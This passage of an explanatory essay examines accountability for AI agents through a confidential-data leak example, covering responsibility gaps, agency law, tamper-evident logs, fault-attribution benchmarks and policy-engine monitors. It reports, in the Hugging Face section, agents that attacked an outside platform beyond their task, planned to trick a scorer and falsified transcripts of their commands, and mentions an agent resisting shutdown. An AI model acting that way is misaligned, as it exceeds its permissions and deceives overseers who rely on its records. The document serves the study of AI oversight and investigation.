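| Deployer | Built and ran the reporting product | Blocked outside email once the agent had read restricted data | The user granted the permissions |
| User (the finance department) | Connected the database and requested the report | Withheld access or listed the permitted recipients | The deployer sold the product for this purpose |
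| Tool provider | Supplied the email connection | Offered a setting that holds messages to outsiders | The tool carried out an authorised request |

All four defences could be true. Cooper and colleagues think engineers can find a way to trace a harm through such a system. But tracing the leak to the email step would not settle whether the deployer should have blocked the message or the finance department should have withheld the data. That depends on what each party owed the others, and on standards of care that may not exist yet.

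It can also be unclear who deserves an explanation. The leak harmed one client, but the same permissions put every client in the database at risk. Cooper and colleagues raise this problem for systems that expose a whole group to a higher risk of error but harm only one member.

**Bugs.** Developers can present software errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. Machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because even a well-built model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94 per cent accuracy, whose developers can describe any missed tumour as one of the errors they expected. Similarly, the model developer might say that its model protects confidential data in 99.5 per cent of tests and that the leak was among the other 0.5 per cent. The deployer might have listed the failure among its product's known limitations, and the finance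 department might tell the client there was a glitch. The excuse is less useful to the tool provider, because its connection worked as designed.

**The computer as scapegoat.** Any of the four parties can also say that the agent decided to send the email. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet plays a part in the harm but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues add that randomness can also be a scapegoat. If the company reruns the task and nothing leaks, the first run may look like bad luck, although people chose to use a system whose runs vary. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a company can switch between calling the error a bug and saying it was within the expected rate, depending on which excuse the client will accept.

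Cooper and colleagues also object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it attributes accountability to the algorithm. Kroll and colleagues used the phrase as a title but placed the duty to produce evidence on designers, so the objection applies less to their work than to the phrase itself.

**Ownership without liability.** Technology companies claim strong rights over their products while using their terms of service to deny responsibility for harm. The developer, the deployer and the tool provider could all do this, and could also refuse an outside audit to protect their trade secrets. Cooper and colleagues describe how a manufacturer can also blame the human user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. In the leaked-deal case, the obvious person to blame in this way is the employee who approved the email. The client did not agree to any of the companies' terms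 of service, but it may still struggle to bring a claim if a court does not recognise the harm it suffered.

The barriers can weaken as expectations change. Many researchers treated discriminatory predictions as a problem to correct, when they could have dismissed them as bugs or as an inherent property of machine learning. This made such predictions harder to excuse. The same could happen with agents. Once it is well known that an agent can cause a leak through two permitted steps, a deployer that takes no precautions will look careless.

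### When nobody seems to be at fault

The barriers mostly make a responsible person hard to find, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with some machines there may be no such person. We normally hold an operator responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, but not if the brakes fail without warning, because the operator no longer has control. He argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine is in principle unable to predict its behaviour, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

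Suppose investigators have a perfect record of the quarterly report and find that all four parties took every precaution experts recommended. The agent still worked the deal into its forecast in a way that no test had produced. Even a better investigation would find no one at fault, but the client's secret has been disclosed.

The argument depends on how much a person must be able to predict to be responsible. Anyone who lets an agent read confidential data and write to outsiders can foresee that something might leak, even if nobody could have known that the agent would use this figure in this email. If responsibility requires only that general kind of foresight, the gap is much smaller than Matthias suggested, though it remains for harms of a kind that no one had reason to expect.

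The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that there are several gaps, with different causes. Matthias described a culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. They add a moral accountability gap, in which people can no longer understand and explain their own part in what happened, and a public accountability gap, in which citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. They also describe an active responsibility gap, in which the people who build and use a system lack sufficient awareness of their duties, ability or motivation to prevent harm. The finance director who accepts the blame but cannot explain the email illustrates the moral accountability gap. A better record and a better-informed director might close that gap, but compensation would not.

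Other philosophers argue that responsibility begins before the machine acts. They reason that a machine has no right of its own to act freely, so anyone who uses it for their own goals lends it their authority and accepts what follows. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The idea of accepted risk fits a company that chose to automate its reports to save money. It is less convincing for an employee whose manager required the use of the agent, or for a buyer whom the deployer misled about the product, and it does not apply to the client, who accepted no risk.

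### Paying without blame

Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountability, where a blameworthy party answers for a harm, from liability, where a party compensates the victim. Strict liability requires compensation even if the victim cannot prove that anyone was at fault. They recommend it for harms to which many people contributed, and would place it on those best able to prevent the harm.

Strict liability could give a deployer a financial reason to check an agent's work. Suppose that one report in 1,000 causes a leak and each leak costs a client £200,000, so the expected harm is £200 per report. A check that costs £50 per report would prevent half of the leaks. If clients must prove fault but rarely can, the deployer saves money by leaving out the check. Under strict liability, the deployer would pay an average of £200 per report without the check and £150 with it (£50 for the check and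 £100 in compensation).

It is harder to decide which party should be strictly liable. Work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh on algorithmic supply chains, discussed on the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, found that most proposed rules assume a single entity controls the system, when often none does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) proposes allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards. These criteria can conflict, for example when a small deployer was best placed to block the email but only the model developer could afford to compensate the client.

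Under strict liability, the company could also pay promptly without answering the client's questions. By Bovens's definition, it would then have faced consequences without giving an account.

### Hiring an agent

Kolt compares AI agents with human agents such as lawyers, brokers and employees. Economists study the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates work to a person who may have different aims or better information. Agency law sets out the duties of people who act on behalf of others. Kolt applies both to AI agents by analogy. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, a computer program cannot legally be an agent.

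Hidden information is a problem both before and after the work. The finance department may not know beforehand whether a general-purpose agent can handle confidential data, and afterwards it may see a polished report without knowing what went into it. A human agent has a duty to tell the principal important facts that the agent knows or should know. This duty is hard to apply to an AI agent because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports that accurately.

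The agent also needs discretion. Suppose the department tells it to send the report to "the usual people", who include an outside consultant. Agency law requires a human agent to interpret such an instruction reasonably, given what the principal would want, and sometimes to ask. A careful human assistant would probably ask before sending deal data to the consultant. An AI agent could do the same, but if it asks too often, the department will again have to approve a stream of requests.

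A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, and so must not profit secretly from the work, help an opposing party, compete with the principal or misuse the principal's confidential information. Kolt wrote in 2025 that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests was limited but growing. The companies behind an agent certainly have interests of their own. A deployer might use the department's data to train new models, and the department might never find out.

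An agent's loyalty to its user does not protect other people. An agent devoted entirely to the finance department would have no reason to protect the client unless the department's own interests required it. Kolt therefore argues that AI agents should serve a wider set of interests than their users', though he leaves open how to choose between conflicting interests.

The same questions arise if the reporting agent passes the deal data to a second agent that draws the charts. Under agency law, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. A similar rule for AI agents would require the department to authorise the second agent, at least in general terms. Kolt notes that it would still be unclear whether the second agent should report problems to the first agent or directly to the department.

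### Pay, reputation and punishment

Principals usually control human agents by rewarding good work, monitoring them and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that these methods will work as well on AI agents. A share of the profits motivates an employee who wants money, and the threat of disgrace restrains a lawyer who values a good reputation, but an AI agent does not by default value either money or reputation. Developers could try to make an agent care about its own wealth, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

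Kolt's claim needs a qualification because developers do use rewards in training. Rewarding a model for protecting confidential data, for example, may make later versions behave better. This training is closer to redesigning a product than to deterring a wrongdoer, since the running agent does not weigh sending the email against a future fine.

Kolt observes that incentives address disloyalty, whereas AI agents often fail because they lack competence. If the reporting agent could not recognise that its forecast revealed the deal, no bonus would have helped. Monitoring can catch such failures, but it is only as reliable as the people or AI systems doing it.

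An AI agent is a poor candidate for the role of the actor in Bovens's account of accountability. It can produce an explanation, but a forum could do little to it that would count as a consequence. If a company switches off the reporting agent, it can start an identical copy the next day. The people and companies behind the agent can lose money, customers and their reputations, so they have to answer for what it does.

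Agency law could undermine this if courts applied it too literally. Kolt quotes the scholar Matthew Oliver, who points out that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. A company could then reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less. Another rule from the Restatement works better because it makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Applied to AI, it would cover both the finance department that chose an unsuitable product and the deployer that failed to test it.

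Kolt is less sure about the requirement that harm be foreseeable, since AI agents can behave in surprising ways. He also warns against copying the rule that holds specialists to a higher standard of care. Under that rule, well-resourced developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies with less capacity to make them safe.

### Instructions with gaps

Even a competent and loyal agent can go wrong because nobody can write instructions for every situation. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some situations unaddressed. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI systems, whose stated goals are also incomplete.

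Suppose the right way to send a report depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the recipient is a client and whether a deal is still secret. A complete set of instructions would have to cover every combination:

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

A general rule can cover many of these cases. "Never email anyone outside the company" would have prevented the leak, but it would also stop the agent from sending clients the reports they had ordered. The department could add exceptions, and each would need its own conditions.

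An agent can do serious harm to interests that its instructions omit. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system optimising a stated objective may push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme. If the department asks only for the most accurate forecast, the agent may use confidential deal data because it improves accuracy.

Agency law uses the duty of loyalty to cover gaps in a principal's instructions. A client does not have to list every way a lawyer might betray them, because the duty applies even where the client gave no instructions. Kolt suggests a similar general duty for AI agents. He also discusses training agents to remain uncertain about what their principal wants, which would make them more likely to ask. Both ideas are difficult to turn into reliable behaviour. Kolt says that translating loyalty into a form AI agents can follow is, on some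 level, the alignment problem itself.

Until that works, someone has to answer for the cases that the instructions missed. The finance department and the deployer could agree in advance that the deployer answers for the product's default behaviour and the department for the databases it connects. Their contract would divide the cost of a leak between them, but the client is not a party to it and would still need its own right to demand an explanation.

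## Reconstructing what an agent did and which step caused the harm

Suppose the client has a right to an explanation and asks how an outsider learned of its deal. The company can answer only from the records it already has, because the agent may take different steps if it is run again.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The first is an agent identifier, a label attached to an agent's output. It could be a line in the header of a request to another company's software. The identifier may reveal only that some agent was involved, or it may point to a particular agent and to an "agent card" that lists its developer, user and permissions. If the leaked email carried an identifier, the client could give that identifier to a regulator, who could find the card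 and ask the deployer to investigate.

Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and does not have to store them. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes a harmful chat message without saving the conversation. Such monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap, because it can flag only what someone can recognise at the time.

Activity logs are kept for later investigation. The deployer can log everything the agent receives and sends, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own tool. Logs may have to be kept after an agent stops running, because harm may appear long afterward. Investigators may also need to combine the logs of several agents.

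An identifier shows which agent acted, but not whether anyone had authorised the action. In work on authenticated delegation by South and others, which Shi and DiFranzo summarise, authority has a limited scope, and a principal can revoke it and an auditor can check it. For the quarterly report, a delegation record might show that the finance director had let the agent read the sales database until Friday, whereas a log of successful logins would show only that the agent had a working password.

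Investigators also need to know which version of the rules applied. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a log can list tool calls without the policy version that allowed them. If the company banned outside emails the day after the leak, an investigator with only the current rules would wrongly conclude that the agent had broken them.

### A chain of three entries

A company that has to answer for a leak has a reason to alter its log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function $H$ turns a record $r_i$ into a short fingerprint $h_i$, which also depends on the fingerprint before it:

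$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Suppose each record has a code number, and a toy function computes the record's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the code and keeping the remainder after division by 97. For the first record, the previous fingerprint is set to zero. At the end of the day, the company gives the last fingerprint, 64, to an outside auditor. Someone later edits the first record so that the agent appears to have read a different database.

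| Entry | Record (code) | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the deal database (41), edited to "read the sales database" (52) | 41 | 52 |
| 2 | Wrote the forecast (18) | 14 | 91 |
| 3 | Sent the email (63) | 64 | 21 |

The auditor recalculates the chain and gets 21 instead of 64, so the log must have changed. Without the outside copy, the company could recalculate all three fingerprints and present a consistent false log. Anyone could cheat the toy function by choosing a code that brings the result back to 64, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with the functions real systems use, such as SHA-256.

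Suppose the database query never entered the log. The chain has only two entries, with fingerprints 18 and 92, and the auditor receives 92. Every later check succeeds because nobody has changed the log. The chain can show that the log hasn't changed since the auditor received the fingerprint, but not that it was complete or true then. Signatures, like those on the receipts of the governance system AgentBound, add evidence of who wrote an entry but don't reveal a missing one. To find the missing query, an investigator needs a second record that someone else kept, such as the database's own list of queries.

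### From a record to an explanation

Two 2021 papers discussed by Shi and DiFranzo address the difference between recording what a system did and explaining it. Kroll argued that traceability must connect how people built and ran a system with the governance purposes its records serve. In their work on reviewability, Cobbe and others treated automated decision-making as a process that begins before the decision itself and continues after it. By that standard, an account of the leak would start when the finance department connected the database. It would include the tests the deployer ran beforehand and what the company did after the client complained.

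*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell and colleagues, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to reconstruct an incident: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Investigators use this material to look for causes in the system itself, in the context in which it ran, and in the agent's errors of judgement. For example, a change log might show that an update altered the agent a week before the incident, or the usage guide for an email tool might show that the tool sends messages immediately instead of saving them as drafts.

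The client has no access to this information. Developers and deployers hold much of it, and some of it, such as users' prompts and the documentation of proprietary models, is sensitive. Ezell and colleagues suggest that these companies either add the information to incident reports or keep it for investigators who request it.

### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning between actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, drew heavily on the agents' written reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found passages in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and others in which they planned to trick the test's automated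 scorer.

Such a passage is good evidence that the run contained the information before the agent acted. If the reporting agent had written that the deal was confidential and then emailed the forecast, the company could hardly claim that the agent had no indication the deal was confidential.

The passage does not prove that the reasoning led to the action, since models do not always rely on the reasoning they write out. A model can also act on information it never mentions, so the absence of a suspicious passage is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. One way to test a passage is to restore the run to that point, remove the passage and let the agent continue many times. If it sends the email as often as it does with the passage included, the passage probably made little difference.

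Investigators also can't assume that a newer model's written reasoning will be as informative as an older one's. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one explanation it considers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which may have left the agents unconcerned about who would read it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect a model's behaviour from evidence such as its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

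### Testing for a cause

The usual test for a cause is counterfactual: would the harm still have happened without this step? Because an agent's runs vary, the answer is a difference between two probabilities. If $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $a'$ is a harmless replacement, the effect of the original action is

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid a_t) - \Pr(\text{harm} \mid a')$$

Suppose the agent leaks the deal in eight of ten continuations after reading the deal database, and in none of ten after reading only sales figures. Reading the deal database then raises the estimated chance of a leak by 80 percentage points. But replacing the email with a saved draft would also have prevented the leak, so both steps pass the test. An engineer might then focus on the step that is easiest to fix, and a court on the step where someone neglected a duty.

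The test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the harm. Suppose the forecast in the email and an attached chart each reveal the deal. Removing only one of them would not prevent the leak, so by this test neither caused it.

An investigator can avoid this mistake by changing both at once, but has to know which combination to try. Another approach divides responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each step adds over every possible order. If the forecast comes first, it turns no leak into a leak. If it comes second, the chart has already leaked the deal and the forecast adds nothing:

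$$\text{forecast's share} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes earlier work that applies this idea to agents, though with validation only on synthetic models. The shares need careful reading because equal shares can reflect different causal relationships. The database query and the email also get half each, although they caused harm only together. Preventing either one would have stopped the leak, whereas the company would have had to remove both the forecast and the chart.

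Harm can also arise when several agents all follow their rules. In Kaptein and colleagues' example of a financial institution, this happens when an advisory agent and a trading agent pass deal information between them. An investigator looking for the first broken rule will find none, but the counterfactual test may identify the handover as the step that caused the harm.

The investigator must also apply the test to the rules. If the institution had required confidentiality labels on the advisory agent's messages and barred the trading agent from receiving labelled material, the breach might not have happened. That shifts attention to whoever set the two agents' permissions without considering them together. Such cases may be common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 records from multi-agent systems, which found that poor coordination and faulty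 system design were as harmful as errors by individual models.

### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Execution paths are often too long for people to read, so researchers have tested whether language models can identify the agent or step responsible for a failure. The Who&When benchmark introduced this task for multi-agent systems in 2025. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains much longer failed runs, in which people labeled the earliest decisive error that was never repaired. *Who&When Pro* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failed runs. The researchers created each one by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. They kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark.

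Canale and Soulis worked without labels by asking a model to choose a step and a replacement action, then measuring whether the change made the agent succeed.

| Benchmark | Failures tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 natural failures | Exact step: 14.2% for the best method in 2025; 30.4–36.4% for five methods in a 2026 comparison |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 natural failures, averaging 156 steps | Exact step: 24.1% for the best method |
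| Who&When Pro | 311 injected errors in one text-game agent | Exact step: 56–59% for three models without special training |
| ReplayRCA | 62 repeatable failures in a simulated office | Best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points |

The low score on LongRCA Bench partly reflects the difficulty of agreeing on an answer. When two people labelled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3 per cent of cases, and in 38.1 per cent their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label each run and found better agreement. They scored 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two projects used different tasks and definitions, so run length may not explain the whole difference.

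Injecting an error avoids disputes about which step was wrong, but it can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the injected error. Picking the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was therefore correct 99.7 per cent of the time.

Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7 per cent. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, those models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without this training lost at most nine. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore be wary of a near-perfect score, because the tool may have learned only how the researchers built the test.

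ReplayRCA, which simulates the back office of an online retailer, comes closest to the counterfactual test. The software restores the exact state before the chosen step, carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue from there five times. Because some runs recover by chance, Canale and Soulis then subtract the success rate of five more runs that keep the agent's original action.

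A diagnosis that is off by one step can make an agent perform worse. In one case, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Most models rewrote the email, and with the best rewrites the agent succeeded in all five runs, compared with one of five with the original. Another model blamed a refund one step earlier and changed its amount. The agent then failed all five runs, although it had succeeded in three of five with the original refund.

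Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models, but no difference between models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. A successful repair does not necessarily show where the failure began, because a later action can sometimes compensate for an early mistake.

GPT-6.1 Sol was better at explaining failures than at preventing them. It raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could see a whole run and knew that the run had failed, but by 30.6 points when it had to intervene in the same runs as they unfolded, without knowing how they would end. The other three models that did both tasks showed no significant difference between them.

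To replay an agent's actions, investigators need the model itself and must be able to restore the environment in which it acted. They can undo a sent email in the simulated retailer but not at a real company, where the outside services the agent used may also have changed since.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their two main sources were a copy of an unsanctioned message board, on which the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

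METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that could not be completed in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They also believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had not implemented that check.

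To look for omissions in the transcripts, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Resets of the agents' workspaces probably explain part of the gap. The agents also communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less.

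Some of the surviving records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler falsification. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

The analysis was also difficult because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The team therefore relied on AI agents for much of the work, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was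 reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

About 700 agents took part, so removing any one of them would probably have changed little, and the counterfactual test is little help in assessing individual agents. It would be more useful to ask whether the attack would have happened without the impossible tasks or the message board. The team could not test this on the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. METR's account of why these agents attacked therefore depends mainly on what they wrote and did.

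The investigation was also limited in scope. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The questions left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

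The report therefore describes in detail what the agents did, but gives little basis for judging which decisions at OpenAI allowed it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations that also look for the cause in particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause. METR acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months.

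### The price of keeping records

Detailed logs are expensive, and they may be spread across several companies. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents would be impractical, and the bank would also have to obtain records from its suppliers. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-risk uses more closely and recording only selected information.

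They cite network security as a precedent, where companies may log one data packet in 1,000. Such a sample can reveal patterns in heavy traffic but is a poor way to reconstruct a single leak. If the company kept a random one in 1,000 of its agents' steps, the chance of keeping both the database query and the email would be one in a million. Selecting records by risk would work better, as it does when an overseer samples actions for review. But someone has to recognise the risks in advance, and the step that matters in an investigation may have looked harmless at the time.

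Logs also create a privacy risk. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of a person's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their user, which governments or deployers could misuse for surveillance. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the detail and the number of records that each party can see. A regulator might receive only summary statistics at first, and would need a compelling reason and perhaps a third party's approval to see a named user's log. These limits protect privacy but slow investigations.

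A workplace log of an agent also records the employees who use it. The finance department's records would show who asked for help, how long each person took to approve an email and who approved without reading. An investigator needs some of this, but a manager could use the same data to rate staff. Chappidi and others (2025), as summarised by Shi and DiFranzo, found that keeping records for accountability can reorganise work, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. Employees who expect their manager to read the log might give the agent carefully worded instructions and agree on the real instructions in conversation. The log would then include everything the agent did but omit what people had actually asked for.

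## Checking each action against rules before it runs

The client could learn from a complete log how its deal leaked, but only after the email had been sent. A policy engine is software that reads the same record while the agent is still working, so it has a chance to stop the email.

### Policies that read the path

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that scores a proposed action between 0 and 1:

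$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, with its registered purpose and owner. $P_i$ is its path after $i$ steps, and $s^*$ is its proposed next action. $\Sigma$ is a shared record of facts that no single agent's path contains. The score is meant to be the probability that the action would break rule $j$.

At the financial institution that keeps its advisory and trading sides apart, the trading agent's own path does not show that the advisory agent has read the deal data. A rule about the barrier between them therefore has to look this up in the shared record, $\Sigma$.

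The engine keeps a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps taken. It uses these instead of rereading the whole path at every step. After each check, it lets the action run, pauses the task (for example, to ask for human approval), or stops the task.

Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to give the same score for the same inputs, so that an auditor can recompute a past decision. A company can still use a language model as a judge, in which case the call to the judge becomes a step in the path and the policy applies a fixed rule to the recorded verdict. An auditor can then reproduce the engine's decision, though not necessarily the judge's.

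### Why prompts and permissions fall short

A company could write "never email deal data outside the company" in the agent's prompt. This makes a leak less likely, but a prompt only changes the probability of each path the agent might take. It doesn't evaluate those paths, so it can't block the email if the agent proposes it anyway.

Access control does stop actions. In its usual form it is a very simple policy:

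$$\pi_{\text{access}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent may perform this type of action} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This policy ignores the path and the content of the action. The leaked forecast and a notice about holiday opening hours both score 0 because they are emails.

This limitation applies more to common access control products than to access control in general. Basin et al. (2012) count history-based access control among the policies that a monitor can enforce, and by 2000 computer scientists were using a ban on sending messages after reading a file as an example of such a policy. Kaptein and colleagues add a way to combine such rules and manage the total risk across all of a company's agents.

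### Scoring the quarterly report

Suppose the company rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 5, and the deal database is rated 3. The agent has read that database and completed 20 of its 200 permitted steps when it proposes to email the report to an outsider. Two of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies give the email a score above zero. One divides the highest sensitivity rating of the data the agent has accessed by the maximum rating, which gives $3/5 = 0.6$. The other divides the number of steps completed by the step limit, which gives $20/200 = 0.1$.

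The engine combines them into the probability that the action breaks at least one rule:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j) = 1 - (0.4 \times 0.9) = 0.64$$

If the company pauses tasks at scores above 0.5 and stops them above 0.8, the engine holds the email until a person approves it. If the agent had read only public data, the score would have been 0.1 and the email would have gone out without approval.

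Across all its agents, the company then tries to get as much useful work done as it can within a risk budget $B$:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum u\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum v_T\right] \le B$$

Here $u$ is the value of a task and $v_T$ is the task's score at its last step. The company has to maximise value as well as limit risk, because it could meet any budget by blocking everything. A budget of 0.1 means the company accepts an average of 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. With 100 tasks running, an average score of 0.001 would use the whole budget. The framework does not specify which tasks to stop when the budget runs out.

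### Three problems with the score

The product rule is correct only if the violations are independent. If they are not, the true probability of at least one violation can lie anywhere between the largest score and the sum of the scores:

$$\max_j \pi_j \;\le\; \Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \;\le\; \min\left(1, \sum_j \pi_j\right)$$

For the email, the range is 0.6 to 0.7, so 0.64 is off by at most 0.06. The range can be much wider with more policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 also combine to 0.64, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1. It would be 0.05 if all twenty were versions of one confidentiality rule, and the engine would then pause a fairly safe email because the company had written the same rule many times.

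Kaptein and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the combined score grows with the number of policies. They first state that it does not grow artificially, but later warn that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. The warning is right because, although the combined score can't exceed 1, every additional policy with a score above zero raises it.

The individual scores are also not yet probabilities. The 0.6 comes from a sensitivity rating, and nobody has counted how often emails like this one break the rule. Kaptein and colleagues call calibrating these scores the central open problem and say that current implementations often treat them as indicators of severity.

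The step-limit policy shows why the difference matters, because an agent that has used a tenth of its steps does not have a 10 per cent chance of breaking the limit with its next one. At step 180, the policy would give 0.9 to saving a harmless draft, which is more than the 0.64 for emailing deal data at step 20. A rule that returned 0 up to the limit and 1 beyond it would avoid this. Until a company has enough labelled records to calibrate its scores, acting on each rule separately would be safer than acting on the combined number.

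The third problem is that the budget uses only the score at a task's last step. Suppose someone approves the email, and the agent then saves a copy of the report as its final action. The data policy returns 0 for any action that sends nothing outside, so the final score is $21/200 = 0.105$, and the task adds only that amount to the company's total even though the email has gone. If the engine had instead stopped the task at the email, the score would have stayed at 0.64, so under these definitions a leak that the engine prevented uses more of the budget than one that happened.

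This error affects the company's accounts but not the check on the email, which the engine scored before anyone sent it. The model of an agent's run in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) avoids the problem. In that model, a run that becomes unsafe stays unsafe, and the cost is counted at the first violation. Kaptein and colleagues' engine could do the same by permanently marking any task that has broken a rule.

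### What a monitor can enforce

Even an engine with perfect scores could not enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a single execution and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The violation must show after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. If $\sigma$ is a path that breaks rule $P$, and $\sigma[..i]$ is its first $i$ steps, then

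$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\ \text{no continuation of } \sigma[..i] \text{ satisfies } P$$

"No external email after reading the deal database" is a safety property. A monitor needs only two states to enforce it. The monitor starts in "not read", switches to "read" when the agent queries the database, and blocks every external email from then on.

A monitor can never detect a violation of the rule "every client who asks for a report eventually gets one", because the agent could still send the report however long the client has waited. The rule is therefore not a safety property. A 24-hour deadline would make a violation detectable, but halting the agent would only ensure that the report was late. Schneider used a similar example to show that monitors cannot enforce even all safety properties, because halting a program does not stop time from passing.

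*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies "edit automata", monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones as well as halt the program. Suppose every payment must be followed by an entry in the accounts, so that a payment breaks the rule until the entry is made. A monitor that can only allow or halt has to block the payment. An edit automaton can make the payment appear to the agent to have gone through, hold it until the agent writes the entry, and then release both.

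Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique can enforce a wider class of rules, which they called renewal properties, as long as doing nothing is allowed and software can check whether a finite path is valid. Under such a rule, an endless path is valid exactly when it returns to a valid state infinitely often. The payment rule is a renewal property because each new payment makes the path invalid until a new entry makes it valid again.

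The technique fails if the agent needs a response from the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then undo the email. Ray shows that an engine that must make a final decision before each irreversible action is less powerful than an edit automaton and can enforce only safety properties.

A company can recover some of this power by delaying actions. If outgoing reports wait in an outbox, the engine can hold one until the agent attaches a required disclaimer. Delay doesn't work for a question whose answer the agent needs before it can continue.

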